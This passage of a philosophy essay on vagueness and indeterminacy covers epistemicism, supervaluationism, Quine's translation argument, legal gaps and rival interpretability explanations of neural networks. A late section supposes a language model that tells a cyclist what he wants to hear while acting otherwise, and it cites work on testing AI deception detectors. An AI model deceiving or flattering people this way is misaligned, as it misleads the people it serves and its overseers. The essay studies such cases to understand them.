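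According to the encyclopedia, this function would have to be unknowable too. We could recognise the right function only by checking that it gave the right boundaries, and we can't know those. Suppose that researchers showed photographs of Alfred's line of men to every English speaker and recorded who called each man bald. One rule might put the limit at the last man whom more than half the speakers called bald, say at 22,000 hairs, and another at the last man whom nine in ten did, say at 15,000. Both rules match everyone's judgement of the clear cases. The epistemicist has to say that a single rule, perhaps neither of these, fixes the meaning of "bald", although we couldn't work out which from any amount of data.

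An epistemicist can reply that nobody has a complete account of how use gives any word its meaning, and we don't usually conclude that words are meaningless. The same kind of reply seemed right about "finite". But we can say what it would be for a machine to halt without mentioning the boundaries of any word. The claim that the limit of baldness is 20,000 hairs and not 20,001 could only be true because of something about our use of "bald", and nobody can say what that is. So the objection is much stronger for "bald" than it was for "finite".

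Some epistemicists have tried to explain why an unknown limit for "bald" seems so unlike ordinary unknown facts. They told Field that finding out certain details of the inside of a black hole is only physically impossible, whereas finding out the answer in a borderline case is conceptually impossible. Field replies in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that epistemicists can't say this. If there is a fact about whether Joe is rich, our inability to detect it is just a limitation of our faculties, which he calls a "medical limitation". Finding out would be conceptually impossible if there were no fact to detect, but epistemicists hold that there is one.

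Delia Graff Fara developed another version, in which the boundary depends on the speaker's interests as well as on general usage. As the speaker moves along the line of men, her interests shift the boundary so that it never falls between the two men she is comparing. This explains why every step looks true while she considers it. Interests can also help settle where the boundary lies, which general usage alone seems unable to do, but a speaker's interests are hardly ever precise to one hair.

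### True on every admissible interpretation

Supervaluationists try to avoid the hidden boundary without changing the laws of logic. They count a statement as settled only if it is true on every admissible interpretation. Suppose "tall", said of a man, has seven admissible interpretations, one for each whole-centimetre threshold from 178 to 184, and we measure everyone to the nearest centimetre. Tom is 181 cm tall, so he counts as tall if the threshold is 181 or lower, but not if it is higher.

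| Statement | Interpretations on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A man of 190 cm is tall | 7 of 7 | Settled as true |
| Tom is tall | 4 of 7 | Unsettled |
| Tom is not tall | 3 of 7 | Unsettled |
| Tom is tall or Tom is not tall | 7 of 7 | Settled as true |
| If Tom is tall, a man of 180 cm is tall | 6 of 7 | Unsettled |
| Taking away one centimetre never makes a tall man not tall | 0 of 7 | Settled as false |
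| Some height is the lowest that counts as tall | 7 of 7 | Settled as true |
| 181 cm is the lowest height that counts as tall | 1 of 7 | Unsettled |

Excluded middle holds in the fourth row, as it did with the two-headed man, because each interpretation puts Tom on one side of the threshold or the other. The next two rows cover the heap argument. A single step, such as the one from Tom to a man of 180 cm, fails on at most one interpretation, so it is never settled as false. The general claim that one centimetre never matters fails on every interpretation, since each has a threshold. The supervaluationist can therefore reject the argument without saying which step is false.

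The last two rows show the drawback of supervaluationism. It is settled that some height is the lowest that counts as tall, but no particular height is settled as the lowest. To many people, the first claim sounds like the hidden boundary they wanted to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that it is true only because every way of making "tall" precise introduces a boundary, not because one of those boundaries is the real one.

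The supervaluationist can also answer the proof that "neither true nor false" leads to a contradiction. If "true" means "true on every admissible interpretation", line 2 of the proof fails for statements like "Tom is tall". On an interpretation that sets the threshold at 180, Tom is tall, but "Tom is tall" is still not true on every interpretation. Field thinks little depends on this choice of words. In a weak sense of "true", calling a statement true adds nothing to making it. In a strong sense, it means that the statement is determinately true. The proof is sound for the weak sense, so "Tom is tall" is either true or false in that sense, but it may be neither in the strong sense. The supervaluationist can therefore still say, as she wanted to, that Tom is neither determinately tall nor determinately not tall.

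Field finds it harder to see what makes an interpretation admissible. If an admissible interpretation is simply a correct one, there seems to be only one, in which "tall" applies to the tall men, and every statement is settled. To get more than one, we have to count an interpretation as admissible if there is no determinate fact about whether it is correct. But we wanted to use admissible interpretations to explain what "no determinate fact" means, so the explanation is circular. The table is still a useful picture of how a borderline statement behaves, and it shows that we can keep excluded middle without believing in a particular hidden threshold, but it doesn't explain why there should be seven interpretations instead of one.

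### A speaker who knows everything

Dorr tries to explain borderline cases through how people use words, without assuming indeterminacy at the start. His glass-of-water examples suggest that people can decline to say "yes" or "no" without being ignorant of anything. To show how this could happen, he imagines the simplest vague language he can.

Two explorers search a jungle separately for trees with fruit. They can make only two sounds, a hoot and a yelp. When one finds a tree, she makes one of these sounds. If the other hears a hoot, he thinks it more likely that the tree has a lot of fruit, and if he hears a yelp, that it has little. His confidence varies smoothly with the number of fruit, so he never thinks one number much more likely than the next. She always knows exactly how many there are, but when the number is middling, say 65, her choice is still hard because either sound may mislead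 him. She has to make one of them, or he won't know that she has found a tree.

Now suppose he can see her at a tree but not how much fruit is on it. She no longer needs to make a sound, so in hard cases she may prefer to stay silent. He can work this out, so he starts to take silence as a sign of a middling tree and a hoot or a yelp as a sign of a clearer case. That gives her a further reason to stay silent at 65, since either sound would now mislead him more. They end up with a practice in which a speaker who knows every relevant fact chooses neither sound.

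Dorr builds a definition on this. A statement is determinately true if the conventions of the language permit us to make it and forbid us to deny it. It is indeterminate if they permit both the statement and its denial, or forbid both. The bare "yes" about the glass with a few drops of water in it was misleading but determinately true, because the conventions permit it and forbid "no".

One reason for believing in hidden limits is that people faced with a borderline case behave as if they don't know something. The explorers behave the same way, and we can explain their behaviour without assuming they are ignorant of anything. An epistemicist could still accept everything about the explorers and insist that "hoot" has a sharp limit.

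### Can anyone know the answer in a borderline case?

Almost everyone who writes about vagueness assumes that if it is indeterminate whether a glass is pretty full, nobody knows whether it is. Field calls this a requirement built into the concept of knowledge. Dorr noticed that this assumption contradicts his own theory. Suppose a woman can see a borderline glass well enough to tell that it is about two-thirds full, and is reluctant to say whether it is pretty full.

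1. By the usual assumption, she doesn't know that the glass is pretty full, and she doesn't know that it isn't.
2. A person is ignorant of a fact if it is a fact and she doesn't know it.
3. If the glass were pretty full and she knew it, she would have a much better reason to say yes. So if she is ignorant of the fact that it is pretty full, her ignorance helps to explain her reluctance.
4. On Dorr's theory, ignorance doesn't explain her reluctance. So it is not the case that the glass is pretty full and she doesn't know it.
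5. She doesn't know it, by line 1. So the glass is not pretty full.
6. The same reasoning about "no" gives the opposite result. It is not the case that the glass is not pretty full and she doesn't know it. She doesn't know it, so the glass is pretty full.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. Dorr avoids the contradiction by giving up the usual assumption. He still holds that nobody *determinately* knows that the glass is pretty full, because knowing something requires it to be true. But he says it is indeterminate whether the woman knows that the glass is pretty full, and also indeterminate whether she knows that it isn't. So she is not determinately ignorant of anything about the glass, and line 1 no longer holds.

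This sounds strange, but Dorr argues that the alternative is worse. He thinks we should keep excluded middle, although he admits that people dislike saying "the chip is red or orange" about a reddish-orange paint chip. He thinks they dislike it because it invites the question "Which is it?", and they can't answer "red", "orange" or "I don't know". The same words are fine when the speaker doesn't know the color. Someone who examines a dead alien's eyes and finds that they respond to longer wavelengths than ours might say, "The aliens' sun must be red or orange," and if asked which, she can say that she doesn't know. People also accept that every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange, and that Arcturus is such a star. They hesitate only to conclude that Arcturus, which astronomers call orange-red, is red or orange. Since the reasoning is plainly valid,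 Dorr concludes that the statement about Arcturus is true but awkward to say.

Anyone who keeps excluded middle and thinks that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case has to accept statements like "This glass is either pretty full or it isn't, but no human being can know which." An epistemicist would say the same. Dorr thinks such statements, rather than the logic, are what most people find unbelievable in Williamson's view. He adds that calling the sentence "the glass is pretty full" indeterminate doesn't help, because that is a point about words, and the unbelievable claim is about the glass.

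This is a serious problem for supervaluationists who say the answer is unknowable as well as indeterminate. They can avoid it as Dorr does, but then they must accept his claim about knowledge and a similar claim about belief. Since knowing something involves believing it, Dorr has to say that it can be indeterminate whether the woman believes the glass is pretty full. Many philosophers think they can tell by introspection that they believe neither answer when they regard a question as indeterminate. Dorr suspects they misdescribe what they find. Asked whether he thinks the glass is pretty full, he would want to say something like "I do and I don't".

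### What should a person believe?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness notes that people become less confident when they learn that a case is borderline. If we believe a ferry is seaworthy and then learn that it is a borderline case of "seaworthy", we can't go on believing it as we did before. Learning that a word has a second correct spelling doesn't make us less confident in the first. Theories of vagueness differ about what should replace the belief that the ferry is seaworthy.

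An epistemicist should treat "Is Tom tall?" like the question of whether the shopkeeper's purse held an odd or even number of coins. If she thinks the hidden threshold is equally likely to be any of the seven heights from 178 to 184 cm, her credence that Tom is tall should be 4/7, or about 0.57, and her credence that he is not should be 3/7, or about 0.43. If nothing favoured either answer, both credences would be 0.5. The two credences always add up to 1 because, on her view, one answer is right.

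Field proposes that our credences in a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1. Suppose Sam is secretive about his money, and we think it 30 per cent likely that he is determinately rich, 20 per cent likely that he is determinately not rich, and 50 per cent likely that he is a borderline case. On Field's proposal, our credence that Sam is rich should be 0.3 and our credence that he isn't should be 0.2. Our credence in "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich" should still be 1, since that is a law of logic. The first two credences add up to 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is how strongly we suspect that there is no determinate answer. For Joe, whose finances we know in full and who we are sure is a borderline case, both credences should be 0.

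This gives Field a way to distinguish a hidden answer from no answer. If someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it, our credences should be 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, but we should have credence 0 both that Joe is rich and that he isn't. This also helps explain why we shouldn't speculate about whether Joe is rich, even though he either is or isn't. Speculating means dividing our confidence between the answers, which we do with the coin but refuse to do with Joe. Field doesn't offer this as a definition of "determinately". He compares the term with objective chance, which we understand through its links with our degrees of belief, though nobody can define it without going in a circle.

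Field extends this to mathematics. Someone whose credences in the continuum hypothesis and its negation add up to 1 may wonder which is right and look for evidence. The further someone's total falls below 1, the more misguided they will consider talk of evidence, and they may think both possibilities are worth developing.

Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, argues that Field hasn't shown that these numbers are degrees of belief. Field begins with ordinary probabilities, which do add up to 1, and takes a person's credence in a statement to be the probability that it is determinately true. Dietz accepts the mathematics but asks why the resulting numbers, rather than the ordinary probabilities, should count as a reasonable person's degrees of belief.

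One standard way to interpret credences is as fair prices for bets. Suppose a woman follows Field's advice about Sam and prices bets by her credences. She would sell for 30p a bet that pays £1 if Sam is rich, and for 20p a bet that pays £1 if he is not. She accepts that Sam is either rich or not, so exactly one bet will pay out. She has taken 50p and must hand over £1, so she loses 50p whatever the truth about Sam.

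A defender of Field might reply that bets are no test of her credences, because nobody can settle a bet on a borderline case. Dietz answers that the same is true of some questions that do have answers. Nobody could settle a bet on the shopkeeper's coins either, yet credences of 0.5 in odd and 0.5 in even seem sensible. To explain why bets matter in one case and not in the other, Field would have to say that there is a right answer about the coins and none about Sam. Dietz thinks this explanation would depend on the idea that Field wanted to explain by means of credences. The objection shows that credences alone can't fully explain what it is for a question to have no answer. It doesn't seem to me to show that Field's view is incoherent, since someone may understand "no answer" first and adjust her credences afterwards.

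Dietz also objects that the gap doesn't measure how strongly a person believes that a case is borderline. Suppose we are sure that Joe is a determinate borderline case of being rich. Our credences that he is rich and that he isn't are both 0, so the gap is 1, and our credence that he is borderline is also 1. Now suppose Kate has a little more money, and we are sure that she is neither determinately rich nor determinately not rich, but also sure that it is unsettled whether she is a borderline case. Our credences that she is rich and that she isn't are again both 0, so the gap is again 1. But on Field's rule, our credence that she is borderline is 0, because it is not determinate that she is. Dietz shows that Field can avoid this mismatch by adopting a stronger logic for "determinately", but that logic rules out cases like Kate's.

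### Which cases are borderline?

Cases like Kate's arise because "borderline" seems to be vague too. In the example of Tom, the thresholds ran from 178 to 184 cm, so a man of 177 cm was determinately not tall and a man of 178 cm was borderline. But a one-centimetre boundary between the determinately not tall and the borderline is no easier to believe in than one between the tall and everyone else. Putting a zone of borderline cases between "tall" and "not tall" replaces one sharp line with two, and putting further zones around those lines only adds more lines. Twilight, the encyclopedia's example, is the borderline between day and night, and it is as hard to say when twilight begins as when day ends.

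A supervaluationist can say that the word "admissible" is itself vague, so that one list of admissible thresholds runs from 178 to 184 and another from 177 to 185. Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that Rosanna Keefe's version of supervaluationism fails to deal with this problem, and suggests that fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree, may do better. But degrees of truth raise a similar question about which man is the last to count as fully tall. An epistemicist has less trouble because she expects not to know where the borderline cases begin. The margin for error that hides the limit of "tall" will also hide the limit of the cases in which we know that a man is tall.

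Some philosophers deny that there are borderline cases of "borderline". Diana Raffman remarks that ordinary speakers never talk about them. Others reply that speakers rarely say "know that I know that I know" either, and that such phrases are confusing but meaningful. Raffman has also found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, and she thinks nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline. Against this, the encyclopedia mentions a language teacher's test, by which a pupil who uses "noonish" without recognising that some times are borderline cases of it hasn't mastered the ending "-ish".

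Field, who allows for borderline cases of "borderline", divides the people who are neither determinately rich nor determinately not rich into four groups. People in the first group are determinately borderline. In the second and third groups, only one side is unsettled. For example, it may be determinate that a person is not poor enough to count as determinately not rich, but unsettled whether she is determinately rich. In the fourth group, it is unsettled both whether a person is determinately rich and whether she is determinately not rich. Field calls these people "hopelessly indeterminate" and thinks that many real cases are like this. So someone who set aside the borderline men before labelling photographs as "tall" or "not tall" for a training set would still have to decide what to do with a man of 178 cm if it is unsettled whether he is borderline.

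## When several interpretations fit all the evidence, is one of them right?

In the borderline cases, the rivals were different places to draw the line for a single word, but whole accounts can also be rivals, such as two theories of the universe, two dictionaries of a foreign language or two readings of a law. Even if both accounts fit everything anyone could observe, one may still be right. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought this was true of physics but not of translation.

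### Quine's distinction

Suppose one physicist says space is curved, and another says it is flat but objects shrink and stretch as they move through it. If they choose the details carefully, their theories will predict exactly the same measurements. The evidence then *underdetermines* the choice, meaning it fits both theories equally well. Quine still thought there was a fact about such a choice, because the two physicists disagree about what is going on in the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he went back and forth on whether to call the rival of our best theory false or to count both theories as true, but he never took the existence of a rival as a reason to doubt our own theory.

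He thought translation was different. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit". Once she has worked out his words for yes and no, she points to other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", and he says yes. When she points to an owl, he says no.

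A second translator guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", which is any part still attached to a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a part of one, so every yes and no fits his guess too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Quine's argument that the translators can't decide between their guesses by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine's reason is that the second translator can also translate the phrase for "is the same as" differently.

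| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| The phrase for sameness | is the same as | is part of the same rabbit as |
| The question about an ear and a foot of one rabbit | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Is this rabbit part part of the same rabbit as that rabbit part? |
| The speaker's answer | Yes, on either reading | Yes, on either reading |

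The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this leaves translators no worse off than physicists, who also have rival theories that fit the data but don't conclude that there is no fact about the world. Quine replied that translation has a further problem. Even if we had chosen a theory of physics that gave the whole truth about nature, leaving physicists nothing to disagree about, both dictionaries would still fit. Quine held that all facts are physical facts, so he concluded that no fact makes either dictionary the right one.

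Taylor (2013), in *Essays on indeterminacy*, tries to state precisely what Quine meant by "no fact of the matter". On his reading, there is no fact of the matter between two dictionaries if they are physically equivalent, meaning that however the physical world had been arranged, either both would have fitted it or neither would. Taylor objects that Quine's arguments establish at most that both dictionaries fit what speakers actually do. If people had used their words differently, only one might have fitted. But this weaker claim seems to be enough for Quine's purpose, because if both dictionaries fit the world as it is, nothing in the world makes one of them right.

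### Can anything favour one dictionary?

More observation rules out many rival interpretations. For example, if "gavagai" meant "food", the speaker would also say it about fish. But more observation doesn't rule out "rabbit parts", because that interpretation is designed to fit whatever the speaker says.

What caused the speaker to say "gavagai" doesn't seem to settle whether he meant a rabbit or a part of one. The light that reached his eyes came from one side of the rabbit, so the rabbit and a part of it both caused his remark. Facts about his brain look more promising, and *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (Moore) mentions them as something a critic could appeal to. If the speaker's brain keeps track of a rabbit as a single thing when it runs behind a bush and comes out on the other side, that seems to be a physical difference between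 him and someone who thinks only of rabbit parts. Quine counted only behaviour, and tendencies to behave, as evidence about meaning. If he was wrong to leave out the brain, the example shows that behaviour doesn't settle the meaning of "gavagai", but not that nothing does. A defender of the second dictionary would have to describe the same brain as tracking a connected group of rabbit parts, and it is hard to say whether this would be a rival account or only a clumsier version of the first.

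Quine agreed that translators should write down "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, but he didn't think this showed that the translation was correct. That is awkward for him, because "rabbit" is also the simpler translation, and in physics he counted simplicity as a reason to accept a theory as true. David Lewis thought that some things are more natural candidates for a word to mean than others. If so, the simplicity of "rabbit" can be part of what makes it the correct translation.

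A mathematical example avoids these difficulties. Mathematicians use *i* for a number whose square is −1, and the square of −*i* is also −1. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* borrows a story from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which some English speakers lost contact with the rest of us before anyone had thought of these numbers, then invented them independently and called them "/" and "\". Which of their symbols means *i*? If we swap *i* and −*i* throughout any true mathematical sentence, the new sentence is also true. So nothing in their mathematics could favour one translation, and neither simplicity nor examining their brains would help. Field thinks it is clearly wrong to suppose that one translation is correct but we can never know which.

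Critics of Quine often object that if meaning is indeterminate, a speaker doesn't know what she means by her own words, and surely she does. Field answers that "refers" and "*i*" are both indeterminate in the sentence "'*i*' refers to *i*", but whichever number we assign to "*i*", we have to interpret "refers" to match, so the sentence is true on every assignment.

Quine's student Donald Davidson accepted that there can be several correct ways to interpret a speaker, but he didn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning. In one of his examples, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. "Rome is a city in Italy" keeps the same truth value because the two changes cancel out. Davidson compared this with measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade. We have to choose a scale and keep to it, but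 nobody thinks the choice makes temperature unreal.

Davidson's comparison works well for cases like Rome and the rabbit, where the rival interpretations differ about what the parts of a sentence stand for but agree about whether the whole sentence is true. Quine also believed that two good dictionaries could translate the same remark into different sentences, one true and the other false. This would matter much more, but he gave no real example of it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he later called it a "conjecture".

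### "Heavier than" before Newton

The history of science has more realistic examples. Before Isaac Newton, people didn't distinguish an object's mass, which is the same everywhere, from its weight, which is how hard gravity pulls on it. This rarely mattered, because on the surface of the earth an object with more mass also has more weight. Field asks what "heavier than" stood for when they used it.

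Suppose object A is on the moon and has a mass of 30 kilograms, and object B is on the earth and has a mass of 10 kilograms. But the moon's gravity is only about a sixth as strong as the earth's, so A weighs about 49 newtons and B about 98. Is A heavier than B, as people before Newton used the word "heavier"?

They had two ways of checking. If they had lifted each object where it lay, they would have said that B was heavier. If they had put both on one balance, on the earth or on the moon, they would have said that A was heavier. On earth, both tests always gave the same answer, so nobody had to decide which one mattered more.

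Before Newton, hardly anything in how people used "heavier than" favoured having more mass over having more weight as the relation it stood for, and no third relation fits better. If the phrase had stood for nothing, nobody before Newton would ever have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another. Field concludes that it "sort of stood for" both relations. If A has more mass and more weight than B, A was determinately heavier. If A has more of only one, there is no determinate fact about whether it was heavier in their sense.

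This conclusion depends on history, and Field says only that the remarks favouring each interpretation were *probably* about equally important. If historians found that people had regularly treated the balance as the final test, that would be a reason to think that "heavier than" had meant "has more mass than" all along. So evidence can show that such a question has an answer. But if the remarks really were about equally important, we could know everything anybody ever said about heavy things, and everything about A and B, and still have no answer to give.

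Field points out that the same thing happened again when Albert Einstein's work revealed that "more massive than" was also indeterminate, between having more rest mass and having more momentum for a given velocity. Suppose an object with a rest mass of 10 kilograms flies past at 60 per cent of the speed of light. Its momentum divided by its velocity is 12.5 kilograms, so it has less rest mass than a stationary 11-kilogram object but more momentum per unit of velocity. A physicist in 1850 who asked which was more massive would have thought that the question had one answer. Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we have missed, so some of our questions may have no answer without our being able to tell.

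### A rule that runs out

Nobody needs to decide whether A was heavier than B in the old sense, but a court has to decide the cases that come before it. Suppose a town forbids vehicles in its park, and the police charge a woman who rode a bicycle there. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule of this kind as an example in 1958. It plainly forbids cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and no lawmaker can foresee every case. Hart concluded that when a rule doesn't settle a case, the judge has to choose. She should choose sensibly, considering the rule's purpose, but the law contains no answer until her decision creates one.

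His American critic Lon Fuller replied that the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle even the clear cases. If veterans wanted to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, we would need to know the rule's purpose to say whether it forbade this. If purpose matters even in clear cases, it may also settle unclear ones.

Ronald Dworkin built a theory on a similar idea, and he used an 1889 New York case to argue for it. A man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

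1. The law contains principles like this one as well as rules.
2. In a hard case, the judge should look for the set of principles that best fits past laws and decisions and best justifies them morally.
3. The right answer is the one that follows from that set, even if only an ideal judge with unlimited time and skill could work it out.
4. In a developed legal system, it will hardly ever happen that two sets of principles are exactly as good as each other.
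5. So hardly any hard case lacks a right answer, even if lawyers never agree on it.

Dworkin also argued that a vague word need not leave the law unsettled, because the law may include a principle for dealing with vague words. For example, the principle might be that courts should convict people only of what a rule clearly forbids. Then even if it is unsettled whether a bicycle is a vehicle, the right verdict is still that the cyclist is not guilty.

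This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a vague word is enough to show that a legal question has no answer. But "clearly" is vague too, so it will be unsettled whether the rule clearly forbids some things, perhaps electric scooters. Judges also disagree about how to deal with unclear wording. Antonin Scalia and Robert Bork both followed the original meaning of the U.S. Constitution, but where that meaning was unclear, Scalia wanted to rely on tradition, while Bork thought judges should not rule.

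Other critics attacked the main argument. Hart replied that principles can conflict or run out just as rules do. J. L. Mackie argued that step 3 makes the law depend on moral judgements, and he didn't believe in objective moral truths that could make one judgement right. The most damaging objection is to step 4. Suppose one set of principles fits more past decisions and another gives them a better moral justification. Unless something determines how to weigh fit against justification, neither set is better overall, and they are not equally good either. Such cases can arise even if exact ties are as rare as Dworkin says.

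So Dworkin gives us reason to expect fewer gaps in the law than Hart's example suggests, but not to expect almost none. The court's verdict doesn't help us decide between the two views, because the judge has to reach one whether or not there was already a right answer, and she will usually write as if there was.

### Several explanations of one network

People who study AI systems have an advantage over historians and translators, because they can look at every part of a system and run it again as often as they like. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what algorithm a network carries out and which neurons carry out each step.

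In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether there is only one such explanation. They trained networks on logic tasks, tiny enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried two methods. In the first, they looked for *circuits*, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical step such as AND or OR. The same neuron can fit more than one step. Suppose its value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when only the second is 1, 1.0 when only the first is 1, and 1.9 when both are. If we count values above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron computes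 "at least one input is 1". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "both inputs are 1". The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

The second method starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its steps, so that changing their values changes the output as the algorithm predicts. For example, one algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers tested only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

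As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match with the second method. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

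This resembles Quine's problem in that the researchers knew everything about the network, but they did not use everything they knew to judge an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the difference with a small system. Its input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we only watch inputs and outputs, the circuit containing A alone, the one containing B alone, and the one containing both all fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it excludes the one with both neurons and still leaves two circuits that fit equally well.

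Now suppose we set the input to 1 and force A to 0. The real system still outputs 1, because B is still 1. The circuit with A alone predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 0 shows in the same way that the circuit with B alone is wrong. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts both results correctly. So there was a fact to find, and we had lacked the evidence to find it. But asking whether the output came from A or from B would have been asking a question with a false presupposition, that it came from only one of them.

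Later studies suggest that larger networks also have many rival circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion adjustable numbers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a proof that several circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour. A big network contains so many possible circuits that some very different ones are bound to produce nearly the same total. If the network's answer leads the alternatives by a clear margin, the small difference won't change it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds, in language models from three families, that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

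Most of these results show that the usual tests are too weak to pick out one explanation, not that no explanation is right. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes how the circuit researchers find depends on seven choices in their analysis, and reports that the resulting circuits don't all do the same thing. If two circuits behave differently in some situation, researchers can put the network in that situation and see which one it matches. This may be very hard in large networks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding a sufficient set of tests as an open problem.

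Some of the variety will remain even after every test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on how much detail we choose to include, so there must be more than one. Choosing among them is closer to choosing one of Davidson's temperature scales than to discovering a missing fact. A road map and a street plan of the same town are both correct. To find a case of Quine's kind, researchers would need two explanations at the same level of detail that contradict each other but match the network under every possible change to its neurons. None of these studies establishes that researchers have found one.

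### Does a language model have a definite belief?

It is less clear how to test what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the question because testing a lie detector requires examples of a model saying something it believes to be false. We can usually guess what an animal wants, and we can see what it does. But a model that only holds conversations does nothing except produce text, and if it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement we should count as its belief. The paper suggests that even for a person, many slightly different statements could describe the same belief, and there may be no deeper truth about exactly which of them she believes. It borrows Quine's phrase "indeterminacy of translation" for this.

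We can use Quine's view of belief to separate the cases. He thought that most reports of belief are factual, because a person's nervous system disposes her to act in some ways and not in others. But if someone professes a belief in the essential nobility of man, there may be nothing in her brain or in anything she would ever do that distinguishes believing it from merely saying it, and then there is no fact about whether she believes it.

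Suppose we ask a model whether a bicycle is a vehicle under the park rule, and it says yes to a park warden and no to a cyclist. If we then let it issue the fines and it fines every cyclist, it probably has a settled view and was telling the cyclist what he wanted to hear. We were missing evidence, and we got it by watching what the model did. But suppose instead that its fines also vary with the wording of the reports, and nothing inside the network stays the same across cases. Then there may be no belief to find, and asking a thousand more times would only tell us how often it says yes.

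*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to models helps to predict what they do. The researchers questioned the models in several ways, inferred a single underlying belief from the replies, and compared it with the models' choices in decision problems. They conclude that belief is useful for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings. Asking a model directly for a probability was a relatively good way to measure its belief, especially for those models. These results are some evidence that the answers and choices of highly capable models have a common source, which on Quine's account is the kind of fact that makes a belief report true. But the decision problems were a small part of what people use language models for, and a model may have settled beliefs about some subjects and not others.

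Successful prediction also leaves open some questions about the content of a belief. Davidson imagined a speaker who often uses "blue" for things that most people call green, such as emeralds. We can interpret her as meaning green by "blue" and believing, correctly, that emeralds are green. Or we can interpret her as meaning blue and being wrong about the colour of emeralds. He thought no fact would make one interpretation right rather than the other, as long as we kept to whichever we chose. If a model talked like this, both interpretations could predict its behaviour equally well, but its statement "that emerald is blue" would be true on the first and false on the second.

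## Which tests show what kind of question one has?

We can usually tell that "How many coins did the shopkeeper have?" and "Is Alfred bald?" are different kinds of question, but explaining how is harder. Philosophers rely on a few tests, such as asking what a witness would have seen or what a speaker who knew everything would say. Five tests cover most of the arguments, and each fails for at least one kind of question.

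Taylor (2018), in *A Minimal Characterization of Indeterminacy*, looks for a description of indeterminacy that people could accept whatever their views on its source or logic. None of the five tests is neutral in this way.

### Full information

One test is whether someone who knew every fact more basic than the one in question, and everything about how people use the words, could work out the answer. If she could, the question has an answer and the rest of us just don't know it. If she couldn't, the question has no answer.

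David Chalmers has set out in detail what such a person would need to know. He calls a truth *scrutable* from a list of other truths if an ideal reasoner could work it out from them. His *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* also defines a stricter version, on which the reasoner can know without any evidence that if everything on the list is true, so is the further truth. According to Donaldson's (2014) *Constructing the World*, a review of Chalmers's book of that name, the list contains the truths of physics, truths about what conscious experiences are like, a marker of where and when the reasoner is, and a statement that nothing is missing.

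Chalmers imagines a "Cosmoscope", a device that holds all this information and lets its user zoom in on any place. He thinks a reasonably intelligent user could find out who Jack the Ripper was and whether there is life on other planets. She could presumably also look into the shopkeeper's purse. Chalmers treats mathematical and moral truths separately, because zooming in would not obviously help with those.

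Borderline cases cause a different difficulty. The philosopher Jason Turner (2014), in *Scrying an Indeterminate World* (not the Turner who bet against dinosaur colours), discusses this argument:

1. Either Alfred is bald or he is not.
2. If he is bald, an ideal reasoner could work out that he is.
3. If he is not bald, she could work out that he is not.
4. So she could work out that he is bald, or she could work out that he is not.

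Chalmers finds line 4 implausible if Alfred is a borderline case of baldness, so he claims only that an ideal reasoner could work out every *determinate* truth. Turner replies that this is reasonable only if "Alfred is bald, but it is indeterminate whether he is" is contradictory. If that sentence could be true, a reasoner who had learned that Alfred's case was indeterminate would still have to find out whether he was bald. So we need a theory of indeterminacy before we can say that she has nothing left to learn.

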